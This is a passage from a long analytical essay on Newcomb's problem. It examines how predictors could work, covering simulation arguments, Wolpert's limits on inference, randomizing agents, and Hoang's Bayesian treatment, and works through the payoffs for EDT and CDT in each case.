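In the second arrangement, the predictor's search has a limit and the agent's doesn't. The agent can therefore run the predictor's program to the end and find out what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes would earn $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, it can prove that taking both would earn $1,000, and it finds no proof of anything better, so it takes both. The predictor can prove this quickly, so it correctly predicts that the agent will take both and leaves the box empty.

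With its extra computing power, the agent gets $999,000 less than in the first arrangement. One could argue that it still chooses correctly, since it can't prove that ZFC is consistent and so has no proof that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. Alternatively, it might do better to decide quickly without running the predictor, because its choice would then be easier to predict. But it is hard to state a general rule for when an agent should stop thinking.

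This example also shows that an agent doesn't become unpredictable just by out-computing the predictor. The predictor uses a short proof that the agent's search must lead it to take both boxes, whatever the forecast, so it never has to run the search itself. If the agent were a contrarian, the predictor could not find a correct proof of either choice and would leave the box empty by default.

### A question every device gets wrong

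In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist Wolpert (2007) proves a limit on predicting devices that doesn't depend on how clever they are. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device's *setup* includes the question and information someone gives it, and its *conclusion* is "yes" or "no". Both depend on the history, because the device is part of the universe.

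The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history that contains that setup, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer at least one yes-or-no quantity. One such quantity is the opposite of whatever the device concludes. To infer it, the device would need a setup in which it concludes "yes" exactly when it concludes "no".

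We can turn this into a question about the future. Suppose the universe is deterministic and a computer will display "yes" or "no" at noon today. Each possible state of the universe at noon in which it displays "yes" would lead to a particular state tomorrow. We collect all of those later states and ask the computer whether tomorrow's actual state will lie *outside* the collection. If it displays "yes", tomorrow's state will be inside, and if it displays "no", tomorrow's state will be outside, so the computer is wrong in both cases, even if someone has programmed the correct answer into it.

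The theorem also applies to devices that observe the present or record the past. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, emphasises that it would hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer.

Laplace's intelligence therefore can't exist inside the universe, at least if it has to answer every question correctly. But something might still be able to predict whether Edith will take one box, since Wolpert also proves that for any quantity there is some device that can infer it. That device might fail on a question about its own display and still be right about Edith every time.

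This second theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could build a device that predicts Edith, or that the device would reach its conclusion before she chose. A device in Wolpert's sense is only a pair of mathematical functions, and the definition doesn't include time. Whether Edith is predictable depends on facts about her and the predictor that neither theorem covers.

The first theorem supports the claim that nothing could predict everything. It extends to agents only if some agent would do the opposite of what the device concludes, as Ismael's box does. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) accept that the theorem doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem and offer a different solution that separates two readings of the game.

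### Agents who toss a coin

An agent can avoid being predicted by leaving its choice to chance. Nozick's predictor discourages this by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. An agent who tosses a fair coin then gets nothing half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $500. This is worse than taking both boxes, so an agent who knows the rule has good reason not to toss a coin.

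To follow Nozick's rule, the predictor needs to know only that the agent will toss the coin, not how it will land. But the rule is harsh if we apply it strictly. Someone who would take one box unless a one-in-a-million lottery came up would find the opaque box empty, even though a prediction that they would take one box would almost certainly have been right.

The forum post *How to formalize predictors* suggests that a predictor might learn the odds of an agent's future coin toss, get a separate random sample with the same odds, or learn the actual result. The table gives the agent's average payoff, using Nozick's rule in the first row and the usual rule for filling the box in the others.

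| What the predictor learns | How often it forecasts the choice correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The odds are 50:50 | It makes no forecast of the choice | $500 |
| "One" or "both", from a separate toss | Half the time | $500,500 |
| "One" or "both", matching the agent's toss | Always | $500,500 |

The last two averages are the same because in both cases the opaque box is full half the time and the agent takes the extra $1,000 half the time. With a separate toss, the agent can end up with anything from $0 to $1,001,000. If the forecast always matches the choice, only $1,000,000 and $1,000 are possible. If the agent takes one box with probability *q*, the average in both cases is:

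*q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000

This is highest when *q* is 1, so an agent choosing its odds in advance would do best to take one box every time.

The post argues for the separate sample. To predict the actual result, the predictor would have to foresee every source of randomness the agent might use, and giving the predictor the exact odds can leave the agent with no best strategy. Suppose the predictor fills the box unless the agent is *certain* to take both. An agent who takes both with probability 1 − ε can expect $1,001,000 − $1,000 × ε. The agent can always do better by making ε smaller, but loses the million if ε reaches zero.

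One commenter replied that the right choice depends on what kind of predictor we have in mind:

- A mind reader would know only the odds until the coin landed.
- A being who could calculate the motion of the agent's hand and the air currents would know the result of an ordinary toss. If the coin relied on quantum randomness, this being could at best draw a separate sample.
- A being who had already seen the universe run from beginning to end, and was now replaying it, would know the result in every case.

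If quantum events really are random, no ordinary predictor could predict an agent who acts on the toss of a quantum coin. This is the strongest of the three claims, and it doesn't require the agent to be contrary or good at calculating. But Lewis and Richardson point out that randomizing makes a person only as unpredictable as the device she uses. The predictor could also know her whole mental state, including her decision to toss the coin, and still not know what she would do.

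### Copying a brain

Most people don't use a quantum coin to make choices, so a predictor might try to foresee those choices by scanning their brains and running copies, though no scan can be infinitely precise. Rummens and Cuypers note that a finite predictor can't measure the world with perfect accuracy, and that even a single quantity might take infinitely many digits to write down. In some physical systems, small errors can grow large. If an error of one part in ten billion doubles every second, it will be as large as the quantity itself after about 33 seconds.

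Scanning also affects the brain being scanned. The philosopher Karl Popper observed that a predictor could avoid this completely only if there were a "one-way membrane" between it and the thing it predicts, which let information out but no influence in. Rummens and Cuypers say that no such membrane can physically exist, but that the influence is often too small to matter. For example, an astronomer can ignore the gravitational pull that her own calculations exert on Jupiter.

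Quantum mechanics also limits what a predictor can copy. No machine can make an exact copy of every unknown quantum state, a result called the *no-cloning theorem*. If a decision depended on the exact quantum state of someone's brain, the predictor couldn't reliably make the copy it needed. Nobody knows whether human decisions ever depend on such fine detail.

These limits matter mainly for a predictor that must never be wrong. A predictor that only has to be right most of the time needs to copy only the features of the agent that affect the choice. Someone who has defended taking one box for thirty years will probably still take one box even if a few of her neurons fire slightly differently.

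A person who is still wavering at the last moment is harder to predict. Suppose that tiny chance events in the brain settle the choice for 2 percent of people, and that the predictor is always right about everyone else. If it guesses about the waverers and is right half the time, its overall accuracy is:

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99

Physical limits would then make it impossible to predict some agents perfectly, but the predictor would still have an excellent record. An agent who knew she was one of the waverers couldn't rely on that record, just as Cassandra's contestant couldn't.

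## The view that omniscience brings in hidden assumptions

Even if a perfect predictor were possible, putting one into Newcomb's problem could change what the agent ought to do. How the predictor gets its knowledge may affect what the agent's choice can cause, or what the agent has reason to believe. An author who calls the predictor omniscient doesn't have to describe its method, so readers can easily miss these effects.

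### An agent that may be a simulation

Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail to predict their choices correctly 9,999 times in 10,000. A person's choice may depend on whether an old memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a sum, so the predictor would have to simulate her surroundings as well. Neal also accepts *functionalism* about consciousness, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. It would have much the same thoughts as the person, and neither could tell from those thoughts whether it was the person or the simulation.

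An agent who knows that the predictor works this way has to consider both possibilities.

| | If the agent is real | If the agent is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What its choice causes | The real agent takes one box or two | The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty |
| What the real agent gains if it chooses one box instead of both | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half. For a follower of CDT, the expected gain from choosing one box is then:

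0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, because the agent's choice may now cause the million to be there. EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. When R is close to 1, this margin is nearly twice CDT's, because EDT also treats the choice as evidence about what the other copy does.

The odds needn't be even. If *s* is the agent's probability of being the simulation, CDT favours one box whenever *s* × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *s*) × $1,000, that is, when *s* is above about 0.001. An agent who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is the simulation expects to gain $9,010 more by choosing one box than by choosing both.

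The argument about a friend who has looked inside the opaque box also stops working. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal points out that the friend may not exist if the agent is the simulation, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking only one box.

### What the simulated agent wants

The sum above values both copies' choices by the money the real agent receives. Whether that is right depends on the agent's utility function. The predictor will presumably switch off the simulation soon after the simulated agent chooses, so that agent never spends any money.

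Suppose the agent plans to give its winnings to a hospital. It wants the hospital to have the money, and it wants this equally whether it is the real agent or the simulation. The sum is then correct. But suppose instead that the agent cares only about its own future experiences. If it is the simulation, neither choice will make any difference to those, so the $1,000,000 drops out:

0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500

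A follower of CDT with these wants takes both boxes, while a follower of EDT still takes one.

Most people are probably somewhere in between. Let *w* be how much the simulated agent values a dollar paid to the real one, as a fraction of how much the real agent values it. If the agent is equally likely to be simulated or real, CDT favours taking one box when *w* × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, which is true whenever *w* is above 0.001.

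Neal doubts that it makes sense for the simulated agent to be completely indifferent to the real one, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure which it is. He adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people expect to become their future selves, while the simulated agent will never become the real one. Still, CDT's recommendation changes back only if the simulated agent is almost completely indifferent to the real one, which would be unusual.

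The predictor doesn't need to know any of this in advance. If its simulation is accurate, it can run the simulation and see what the agent does, without working out whether the agent cares about its copies.

### Prediction without a conscious copy

One reply is that accurate prediction doesn't always require simulation. If a program does an hour of arithmetic and then prints "one" whatever the result, anyone who reads its last line can predict the output without running it. But Neal's claim is about people, and he thinks anyone who believes there is another way to predict them should at least suggest a method that doesn't rely on backward causation. This is a reasonable request, but our failure to think of a method doesn't prove that there is none.

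An omniscient being might know the agent's choice without simulating anything. But the agent could ignore the simulation argument only if it were almost certain of this, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of simulation is enough to change what CDT recommends.

Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation would have no experiences. An agent who knows it is conscious could then conclude that it is not the simulation. Neal thinks we should treat such a predictor like one that sorts people into categories, in which case CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

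The version with a conscious simulation also may not be Newcomb's problem, since the agent no longer knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that one could exclude it for this reason, but he thinks that no Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction of people would then be possible. Either way, the argument weakens a popular case for EDT, which is that many people feel taking one box is obviously right when the predictor is almost never wrong. If such a predictor has to simulate the agent, taking one box can also be right under CDT.

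The details of the simulation can matter too. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If every copy takes one box with probability *p*, at least two of the three simulations do so with probability:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The real agent does best when *p* is about 0.99983, which gives it average winnings of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if every copy always took one box. A single simulation that chooses both boxes is outvoted, so the real agent can occasionally take the extra $1,000 at very little risk to the million. This small gain shows that the copies needn't all make the same choice.

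A predictor can also simulate the agent and still be fairly inaccurate. Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after a highly accurate simulation. Suppose the assistant reverses the simulation's result 10 percent of the time. Taking one box in the simulation then raises the chance of the million from 10 to 90 percent, which is worth $800,000, and one-boxing is still better by $399,500 under CDT. The simulation argument therefore depends on the predictor's method, and near-perfect accuracy matters mainly as evidence of that method.

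### Falsehoods told to a simulation

Omega is supposed to be completely honest, and it usually tells the agent that it has already filled the boxes. If Omega predicts by simulation, it has to tell the simulated agent the same thing before it has filled them. In counterfactual mugging, Omega would sometimes have to tell the simulated agent that a coin had landed tails when it had landed heads. The simulation is useful to Omega only because the simulated agent believes these false statements.

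Omega could avoid lying by telling both copies, "Either I am simulating you, or I have already made my prediction," which is true whichever copy hears it. But the agent then learns that it may be a simulation, so a follower of CDT who cares about the real agent will take one box.

Alternatively, Omega could make the usual announcement only to the real agent. The simulated agent would then hear something different and might respond differently, which would make the forecast less reliable. And if the agent knew Omega was honest even with simulations, it could infer from the announcement that it was real.

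A predictor that doesn't create a conscious copy avoids this difficulty, because it can work out how an agent would respond to a statement without making that statement to anyone. The charge of dishonesty therefore applies only to predictors that create a mind capable of being misled.

### Two games in one description

Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's problem leaves out something more basic than the predictor's method. They call someone who takes one box "Fearful" and someone who takes both "Realist", and claim that the two play different games.

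Let *y* be the agent's choice and *g* the predictor's forecast. The *joint probability* P(*y*, *g*) is the probability that a particular choice and a particular forecast occur together. There are two ways to write it as a product:

- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)
- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Here P(*g* | *y*) is the probability of the forecast given the choice, and P(*y* | *g*) is the probability of the choice given the forecast. Both equations are always true. Fearful and Realist disagree about which of these probabilities each player controls.

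| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor sets | P(*g* \| *y*), its accuracy for each choice | P(*g*), how often it makes each forecast |
| The agent sets | P(*y*), how often it makes each choice | P(*y* \| *g*), which must be the same for both forecasts |
| Best choice | One box, if the predictor is accurate enough | Both boxes |

Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about each choice, and the agent takes one box half the time. Then the agent takes one box 90 percent of the time when the forecast is "one", but only 10 percent of the time when the forecast is "both". In Realist's game, these two figures have to be equal.

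Wolpert and Benford prove that the same conflict arises whenever the predictor is equally accurate for both choices and better than a coin toss, unless the agent always makes the same choice. They conclude that the conflict doesn't depend on perfect accuracy. In a fuller version of the paper, they add that it doesn't depend on the two players' utility functions either, since it arises from the probabilities alone. If they are right, the paradox would remain even if the predictor knew exactly what the agent wants.

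They also point out that their equations don't include time. The predictor could make its "prediction" after the choice, or even watch the agent choose. Fearful would then be worried about a sharp-eyed observer, and Realist would be assuming she could hide her choice so well that the observer could only guess.

This comparison shows the weakness of their solution. Neal objects that Realist's game discards the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. If the choice and the forecast are independent, the choice is no evidence about what is in the box, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

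CDT's case for taking both boxes doesn't require the choice to be statistically independent of the forecast. Carl, the CDT follower who values every dollar equally, can agree that his choice is excellent evidence about the forecast. He takes both boxes because his choice doesn't *cause* the forecast. Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid the concept of causation, which they consider controversial, but EDT and CDT disagree precisely about whether causation matters. Wolpert and Benford's proof establishes that an agent's choice can't be statistically independent of a forecast that is accurate for both choices, but it doesn't show that people who take both boxes have to assume independence.

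### Accuracy overall and accuracy for each choice

As Neal reports, the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that a predictor can be right about nearly everyone without being right about nearly everyone who makes a particular choice. The usual description does not rule this out.

For example, suppose 10,000 people play, and 9,900 take both boxes while 100 take one. The table compares two predictors with the same overall record.

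| | Always forecasts "both" | Equally skilled with each group |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 9,900 who take both | 9,900 | 9,801 |
| Right about the 100 who take one | 0 | 99 |
| Accuracy overall | 99% | 99% |
| EDT's expected payoff from one box | $0 | $990,000 |
| EDT's expected payoff from both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

EDT recommends taking both boxes with the first predictor, which has no skill, and one box with the second. An agent who knew only that the predictor was right 99 percent of the time couldn't tell which recommendation applied, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

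Neal replies that we can require the predictor to be accurate for each choice. Most people already understand the problem this way, and accuracy for each choice measures the predictor's skill regardless of how popular the choices are. The reply seems right, though it means that authors should state an accuracy figure for each choice or say that the two are equal.

Unequal accuracy rates can make EDT's advice less appealing. Neal considers an accuracy of 20 percent for people who take one box and 90 percent for people who take both. EDT recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $200,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. But to follow this advice, the agent has to leave $1,000 behind while believing that the opaque box is probably empty. Neal wonders whether people who say they accept EDT would do this.

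An omniscient predictor leaves no such gap, since it is right about everyone, whichever choice they make.

### Whether the agent is free to choose

Readers of Newcomb's problem usually assume that the agent has a real choice and that the predictor knows what it will choose. The philosopher J. L. Mackie claimed in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets everything we naturally take the problem to require. According to Neal, Mackie also thought it pointless to ask what the agent should do if its earlier character already determines its choice. Mackie softened this view for cases where the agent's character leaves some room for a different choice, in which case the predictor can't be perfect.

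The usual reply is *compatibilism*, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier causes determine their choices. On this view, an agent chooses freely if the choice comes from its own reasoning and would have been different if it had found different reasons convincing. An accurate predictor foresees this reasoning but doesn't replace it. Neal requires only that the agent be free in the ordinary sense of being able to think again and reach a new conclusion. He cites the philosopher James M. Joyce for a fuller argument that this freedom is consistent with the conditions of the problem.

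Pollock, who imagined the predictor that relies on a gene, came close to Mackie's view. He suggested that if some complex property of a person determines her choice even after careful thought, she isn't really choosing. Neal answers that her choice would then be involuntary whether or not a predictor used the property. This is a good answer, because if determinism takes away our freedom, it does so when we choose lunch as well as when we choose boxes, and asking what anyone should do would be equally pointless in both cases.

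Mackie's broader claim is harder to dismiss. Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories and is moderately accurate, seems to fit the description of the problem, but Mackie had a highly accurate predictor in mind. Neal says such a predictor would have to simulate people, and it is unclear whether that would still be Newcomb's problem. Mackie may therefore have been right about near-perfect predictions of human beings, even if his worry about freedom was misplaced.

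### A demon that mirrors the agent

Slezak (2005) argues in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that Newcomb's problem has no right answer because it is a disguised logical paradox. He compares it to Escher's drawing of a staircase that seems to climb forever but returns to where it began. In his view, philosophers who look for a realistic explanation of the predictor's success have misunderstood the problem. He sees the predictor, which he calls a demon, as a kind of mirror, and holds that the agent is really playing against itself.

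He presents the paradox in two lines:

1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together these imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. Slezak compares this to the Liar paradox, in which a sentence states that it is false, so it is true if and only if it is false.

The contradiction follows from Slezak's two lines, but the first isn't part of Newcomb's problem. It describes a contrarian, who creates a contradiction only if he can discover the forecast. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the forecast and has no wish to defy it. The demon predicts that Carl will take both boxes, and Carl takes them and leaves with $1,000, which involves no contradiction.

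Slezak could answer that anyone who takes both boxes would like to outwit the demon. He criticises the philosopher Simon Burgess for suggesting that the agent commit to one box and then take both, because a reliable demon would foresee the switch. He is right that this plan is hopeless against a perfect predictor. But people can wish for $1,001,000 without believing they will get it, and CDT's argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on fooling the demon.

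Slezak also rejects the idea that an earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the choice. He thinks that only the brain state at the moment of decision matters, and that a scan of any earlier state would leave room for the agent to do something else. But if the earlier state reliably leads to the later one, a scan of the earlier state is enough to predict the choice, just as a doctor who sees the first signs of measles can predict the rash.

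Slezak's own proposed experiment seems to rely on the same idea. Electrodes on the scalp can detect activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and he suggests connecting them to a computer that fills the opaque box in that interval. The computer would predict the choice from an earlier brain state. Neal dismisses this version for a different reason, which is that less than half a second leaves the agent no time to think after the prediction.

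Slezak's demon is right only 95 percent of the time. The contradiction requires the forecast to match the choice every time, so strictly speaking it doesn't arise for his demon. A contrarian who discovered the forecast would be among the 5 percent of people whose choices the demon gets wrong.

### How an agent could be certain

Neal declines to discuss a perfect predictor partly because he can't see how an agent could be certain that it faced one. An author who stipulates that Omega never makes a mistake must also stipulate that the agent is sure of this, because the agent chooses according to what it believes.

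A long record isn't enough. Leslie's Professor Laplace had been right twenty thousand times. If he actually made one mistake in every million forecasts, his chance of a flawless record over twenty thousand would still be:

(1 − 0.000001)^20,000 ≈ 0.98

The record therefore gives the agent almost no help in deciding whether the professor is perfect or only extremely good.

Asking the predictor might not help either. The philosopher Robert Bass argues that no being could know that it was omniscient. He imagines "hiders", beings that can conceal themselves perfectly from everyone else. A supposedly omniscient being would have to know whether any hiders existed, but a world with a hider would look the same to it as a world without one. Proving that some omniscient being exists wouldn't be enough, because a being with the proof would still need to know that the proof was about itself.

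Bass isn't writing about Newcomb's problem, and he concedes that he hasn't shown hiders to be possible in the sense his argument needs. But the agent in that problem faces a similar difficulty, because even if it could prove that a perfect predictor exists somewhere, it would still have to establish that the one with the boxes was that predictor and had no undetected flaw.

This uncertainty hardly affects EDT, which recommends one box at any accuracy above 50.05 percent. It can greatly affect CDT, because an agent who sees an astonishing record will look for an explanation. Phyllis McKay, whom Neal and Slezak both discuss, suggests that the agent might come to suspect cheating, or to think that its choice may influence what is in the box. For instance, someone might slip the money out through a trapdoor when the agent reaches for both boxes. An omniscient being might also see the future directly,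 in which case the choice would cause the forecast.

Let *c* be the agent's probability that its choice affects the contents of the opaque box in some such way. If it does, taking one box is better by $999,000. If it doesn't, taking both is better by $1,000. For a follower of CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is:

*c* × $999,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000 = *c* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive whenever *c* is greater than 0.001. An agent who thought there was a 1 percent chance of a trapdoor could expect to gain $9,000 by taking one box.

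Slezak objects that McKay is rewriting the story to remove the puzzle. Nozick certainly meant to exclude backward causation, and an author can exclude trapdoors too. But the agent also has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that these exclusions hold, which gets harder as the predictor gets more impressive.

### Accurate predictors and perfect ones

Few of these charges apply only to perfect predictors. Many also apply to fallible predictors, depending on how the predictor works or what the agent believes about it, and Levi's applies only to fallible predictors.

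| Charge | Predictors it applies to |
|---|---|
| The agent may be a simulation | Any that creates a conscious copy; on Neal's view, this includes every near-perfect predictor of people |
| Omega tells a simulated agent falsehoods | Any that creates a conscious copy and gives it the usual announcement |
| The choice can't be independent of the forecast | Any that is better than chance for both choices, though CDT doesn't need independence |
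| The choice may affect what is in the box | Any whose success the agent can't confidently explain in another way |
| Overall accuracy doesn't fix accuracy for each choice | Fallible ones only |
| The agent's character leaves it no real choice | Mainly perfect ones, and compatibilists reject the charge even there |
| The demon makes the problem contradictory | Perfect ones only, and only if the agent can defy the forecast |
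| The agent can't be certain that the predictor is infallible | Perfect ones only |

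## Whether the predictor knows more about the agent than the agent does

An omniscient predictor knows everything the agent knows about itself, and more. To find out which part of this knowledge matters in Newcomb's problem, we need a predictor whose advantage over the agent we can vary. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, a 2020 preprint by Lê Nguyên Hoang, describes one. It divides an agent, Alice, into Emma, who forms beliefs, and Dan, who makes decisions. Instead of being omniscient, the predictor has all of Emma's data and perhaps some that she lacks.

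### Emma, Dan and a weighted coin

Emma updates her prior by the laws of probability, and she assigns a probability to what Dan will do just as she does to rain tomorrow. Hoang assumes that she is never certain about Dan, because he might change slightly before he decides, even if she has inspected him carefully.

Omega collects a large amount of data about Alice and the world, and works out the probability that Dan will take one box. It then tosses a coin weighted to land heads with that probability, and puts the prize in the opaque box if it does. If Omega is 70 percent sure that Dan will take one box, the opaque box has a 70 percent chance of being full. If Omega were certain about Dan, this would be the classical version of the problem.

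The result uses five symbols:

- *r* is the money in the clear box.
- R is the prize that may be in the opaque box (and no longer the predictor's accuracy).
- ω is Omega's probability that Dan will take one box.
- *p* is Emma's own probability that Dan will take one box, which lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- σ² is the *variance* of ω from Emma's point of view, meaning the average squared distance between ω and the value she expects it to have.

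Emma doesn't know ω, because she hasn't seen Omega's extra data, but she can have expectations about its value. If she thinks Omega is equally likely to have arrived at 40 percent or 60 percent, ω is always 0.1 from its average, so σ² is 0.01. If she thinks Omega has no relevant data beyond her own, σ² is zero.

Emma compares the reward she would expect given that Dan takes one box with the reward she would expect given that he takes both. This is the comparison EDT makes, although Hoang calls it a counterfactual preference.

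### How much more Omega has to know

Suppose Emma believes that Omega reasons by the laws of probability, has the same prior as she does, and has all her data. Hoang's Theorem 2 states that taking one box is then at least as good as taking both exactly when:

*r*/R ≤ σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The proof takes six steps. E(...) stands for the value that Emma expects.

1. If Emma learned Omega's forecast, she would adopt it as her own, because Omega started from her prior and has already taken everything she knows into account. Given ω, her probability that Dan takes one box is therefore ω.
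2. Her present probability must equal the average of the forecasts she might learn, so *p* = E(ω).
3. Omega fills the box with probability ω, so Emma's overall probability that the box is full is also E(ω), which is *p*.
4. Once we fix ω, the coin toss and Dan's choice are independent. The probability that the box is full and Dan takes one box is then ω × ω. Averaged over Emma's uncertainty about ω, this is E(ω²), which equals *p*² + σ² by the definition of variance. Dividing by *p*, the probability that Dan takes one box, gives the chance of a full box given that choice: *p* + σ²/*p*.
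5. In the same way, the probability that the box is full and Dan takes both is ω(1 − ω), which averages *p* − *p*² − σ². Dividing by 1 − *p* gives the chance of a full box given that he takes both: *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*).
6. Taking one box is at least as good when R(*p* + σ²/*p*) ≥ *r* + R(*p* − σ²/(1 − *p*)). The R*p* on each side cancels, leaving Rσ²(1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*)) ≥ *r*. The sum in brackets equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and dividing both sides by R gives the theorem.

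(Hoang reaches the fifth step by another route. The last line of his proof has a 1 where there should be a *p*, but the formula he states is correct.)

*p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of Dan's choice, if we count one box as 1 and both as 0. The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore the share of Emma's uncertainty about Dan that she expects Omega's extra data to remove. It is also the difference between the two chances in steps 4 and 5. With the usual sums of money, *r*/R is 0.001, so Omega's extra data need only remove a thousandth of her uncertainty.

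Suppose *r* is $1,000, R is $1,000,000, and Emma thinks Dan is as likely to take one box as both. The threshold is then:

σ² = 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025

The threshold variance is 0.00025. Its square root, σ, is about 0.016, so Omega's forecast needs to vary by only about 1.6 percentage points around 50 percent. At the threshold, the chance of a full box is 0.5 + 0.00025/0.5 = 0.5005 if Dan takes one box and 0.4995 if he takes both. Either choice has an expected payoff of $500,500.

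The next table keeps *p* at 0.5 and varies what Emma expects of Omega. Where it gives two forecasts, she thinks them equally likely.

| Omega's possible forecasts | σ² | Chance of a full box: one / both | Expected payoff: one | Expected payoff: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 49% or 51% | 0.0001 | 0.5002 / 0.4998 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 48% or 52% | 0.0004 | 0.5008 / 0.4992 | $500,800 | $500,200 |
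| 10% or 90% | 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.18 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 1 / 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the fourth row, Omega's best guess is right 90 percent of the time, but the contents of the box match Dan's choice only 82 percent of the time, because the weighted coin sometimes lands against the guess. The exact threshold depends on this coin. If Omega instead filled the box whenever ω was at least one half, the forecasts in the second row would be accurate enough for taking one box to pay more, $510,000 compared with $491,000.

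The simpler rule can also have the opposite effect. Suppose Emma thinks Omega's forecast is either 85 or 95 percent. With the weighted coin, she would favour taking one box, which has an expected payoff of about $903,000, compared with $876,000 for taking both. Under the simpler rule, the box is certain to be full, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000, even though Omega still knows more about Dan than she does.

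### From equal knowledge to near omniscience

Hoang's first corollary is that if Omega has only Emma's data, σ² is zero and she favours taking both boxes for any sums of money. A predictor could therefore satisfy knowledge inclusion and a follower of EDT would still have no reason to leave the $1,000. The case for taking one box depends entirely on what the predictor knows about the choice that the agent doesn't.

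But Alice's prospects still depend on *p*. If Emma is 99 percent sure that Dan will take one box, she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $991,000 from taking both. If she is only 1 percent sure, those amounts fall to $10,000 and $11,000. Alice would much rather be the first kind of agent, although taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 in each case.

Hoang's Emma takes Dan's tendencies as given and judges only what he does next, but an agent who could set *p* would face a different problem. Neal mentions a similar rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor foresees the probability that the agent will take one box and fills the box with that same probability. EDT then recommends setting the probability to 1, and CDT recommends setting it to 0. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee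 and colleagues (2026) also build a learning agent that evaluates whole policies, because others may respond to a policy and not just to single actions. Their agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed result across the hypotheses it considers plausible, and they report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

As Omega gathers more data, σ² can rise but never fall. Data irrelevant to Dan's choice, such as where Alice keeps her spare key, would presumably leave it unchanged. Suppose an interview would move Omega's estimate from 50 percent to either 40 or 60 percent, which makes σ² 0.01. A brain scan would then move the estimate another 20 points up or down, adding 0.04. The total of 0.05 is a fifth of Emma's uncertainty about Dan, so the chance of a full box is now 60 percent if he takes one box and 40 percent if he takes both.

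Hoang calls the predictor at the far end *quasi-omniscient*. Emma rules out any forecast between δ and 1 − δ, for some small δ. If δ is 0.01, Omega must be at least 99 percent sure of one choice or the other. If *p* is 0.5, then even in the least favourable case, where the forecast is always exactly 1 or 99 percent, Emma expects $980,200 from one box and $20,800 from both. Hoang proves that for any prize larger than the sum in the clear box, and any fixed *p*, Emma will favour one box if δ is small enough. If the clear box held more than the prize, she would favour both boxes however much Omega knew.

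Omega counts as quasi-omniscient only if δ is much smaller than Emma's own remaining doubt. Suppose she is 99.9 percent sure that Dan will take one box, and Omega is also 99.9 percent sure because it has the same data she has. Omega then rules out every intermediate forecast and will almost certainly be right, but it knows no more than Emma does, and she favours taking both boxes. Hoang therefore treats quasi-omniscience as a fact about what Emma expects of Omega rather than a fundamental property of Omega.

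### A prize where Emma doesn't expect Dan to go

A predictor with no extra knowledge can still cause trouble if it chooses the payoffs differently. In Hoang's Theorem 1, Dan chooses among *n* opaque boxes. Emma is convinced that Omega has exactly her data and knows her prior, so Omega can work out how likely she thinks Dan is to choose each box. Omega goes through the boxes in order and puts the prize in the first box to which she assigns a probability of 1/*n* or less. Such a box must exist, because *n* probabilities all greater than 1/*n* would add up to more than 1.

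Suppose there are three boxes, and Emma gives probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent to Dan choosing the first, second and third. The prize goes in the second box, because it is the earliest in the order with a probability of at most one third. Emma can work this out too, so she knows where the prize is and expects, with 70 percent probability, that Dan will miss it. In general, with *n* boxes, she gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to Dan making a decision that she considers bad.

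Emma cannot solve the problem simply by telling Dan where to look. If this made her 90 percent sure that he would choose the second box, Omega would have put the prize in the first. Omega has her final data, so any attempt to correct Dan has already affected where the prize is.

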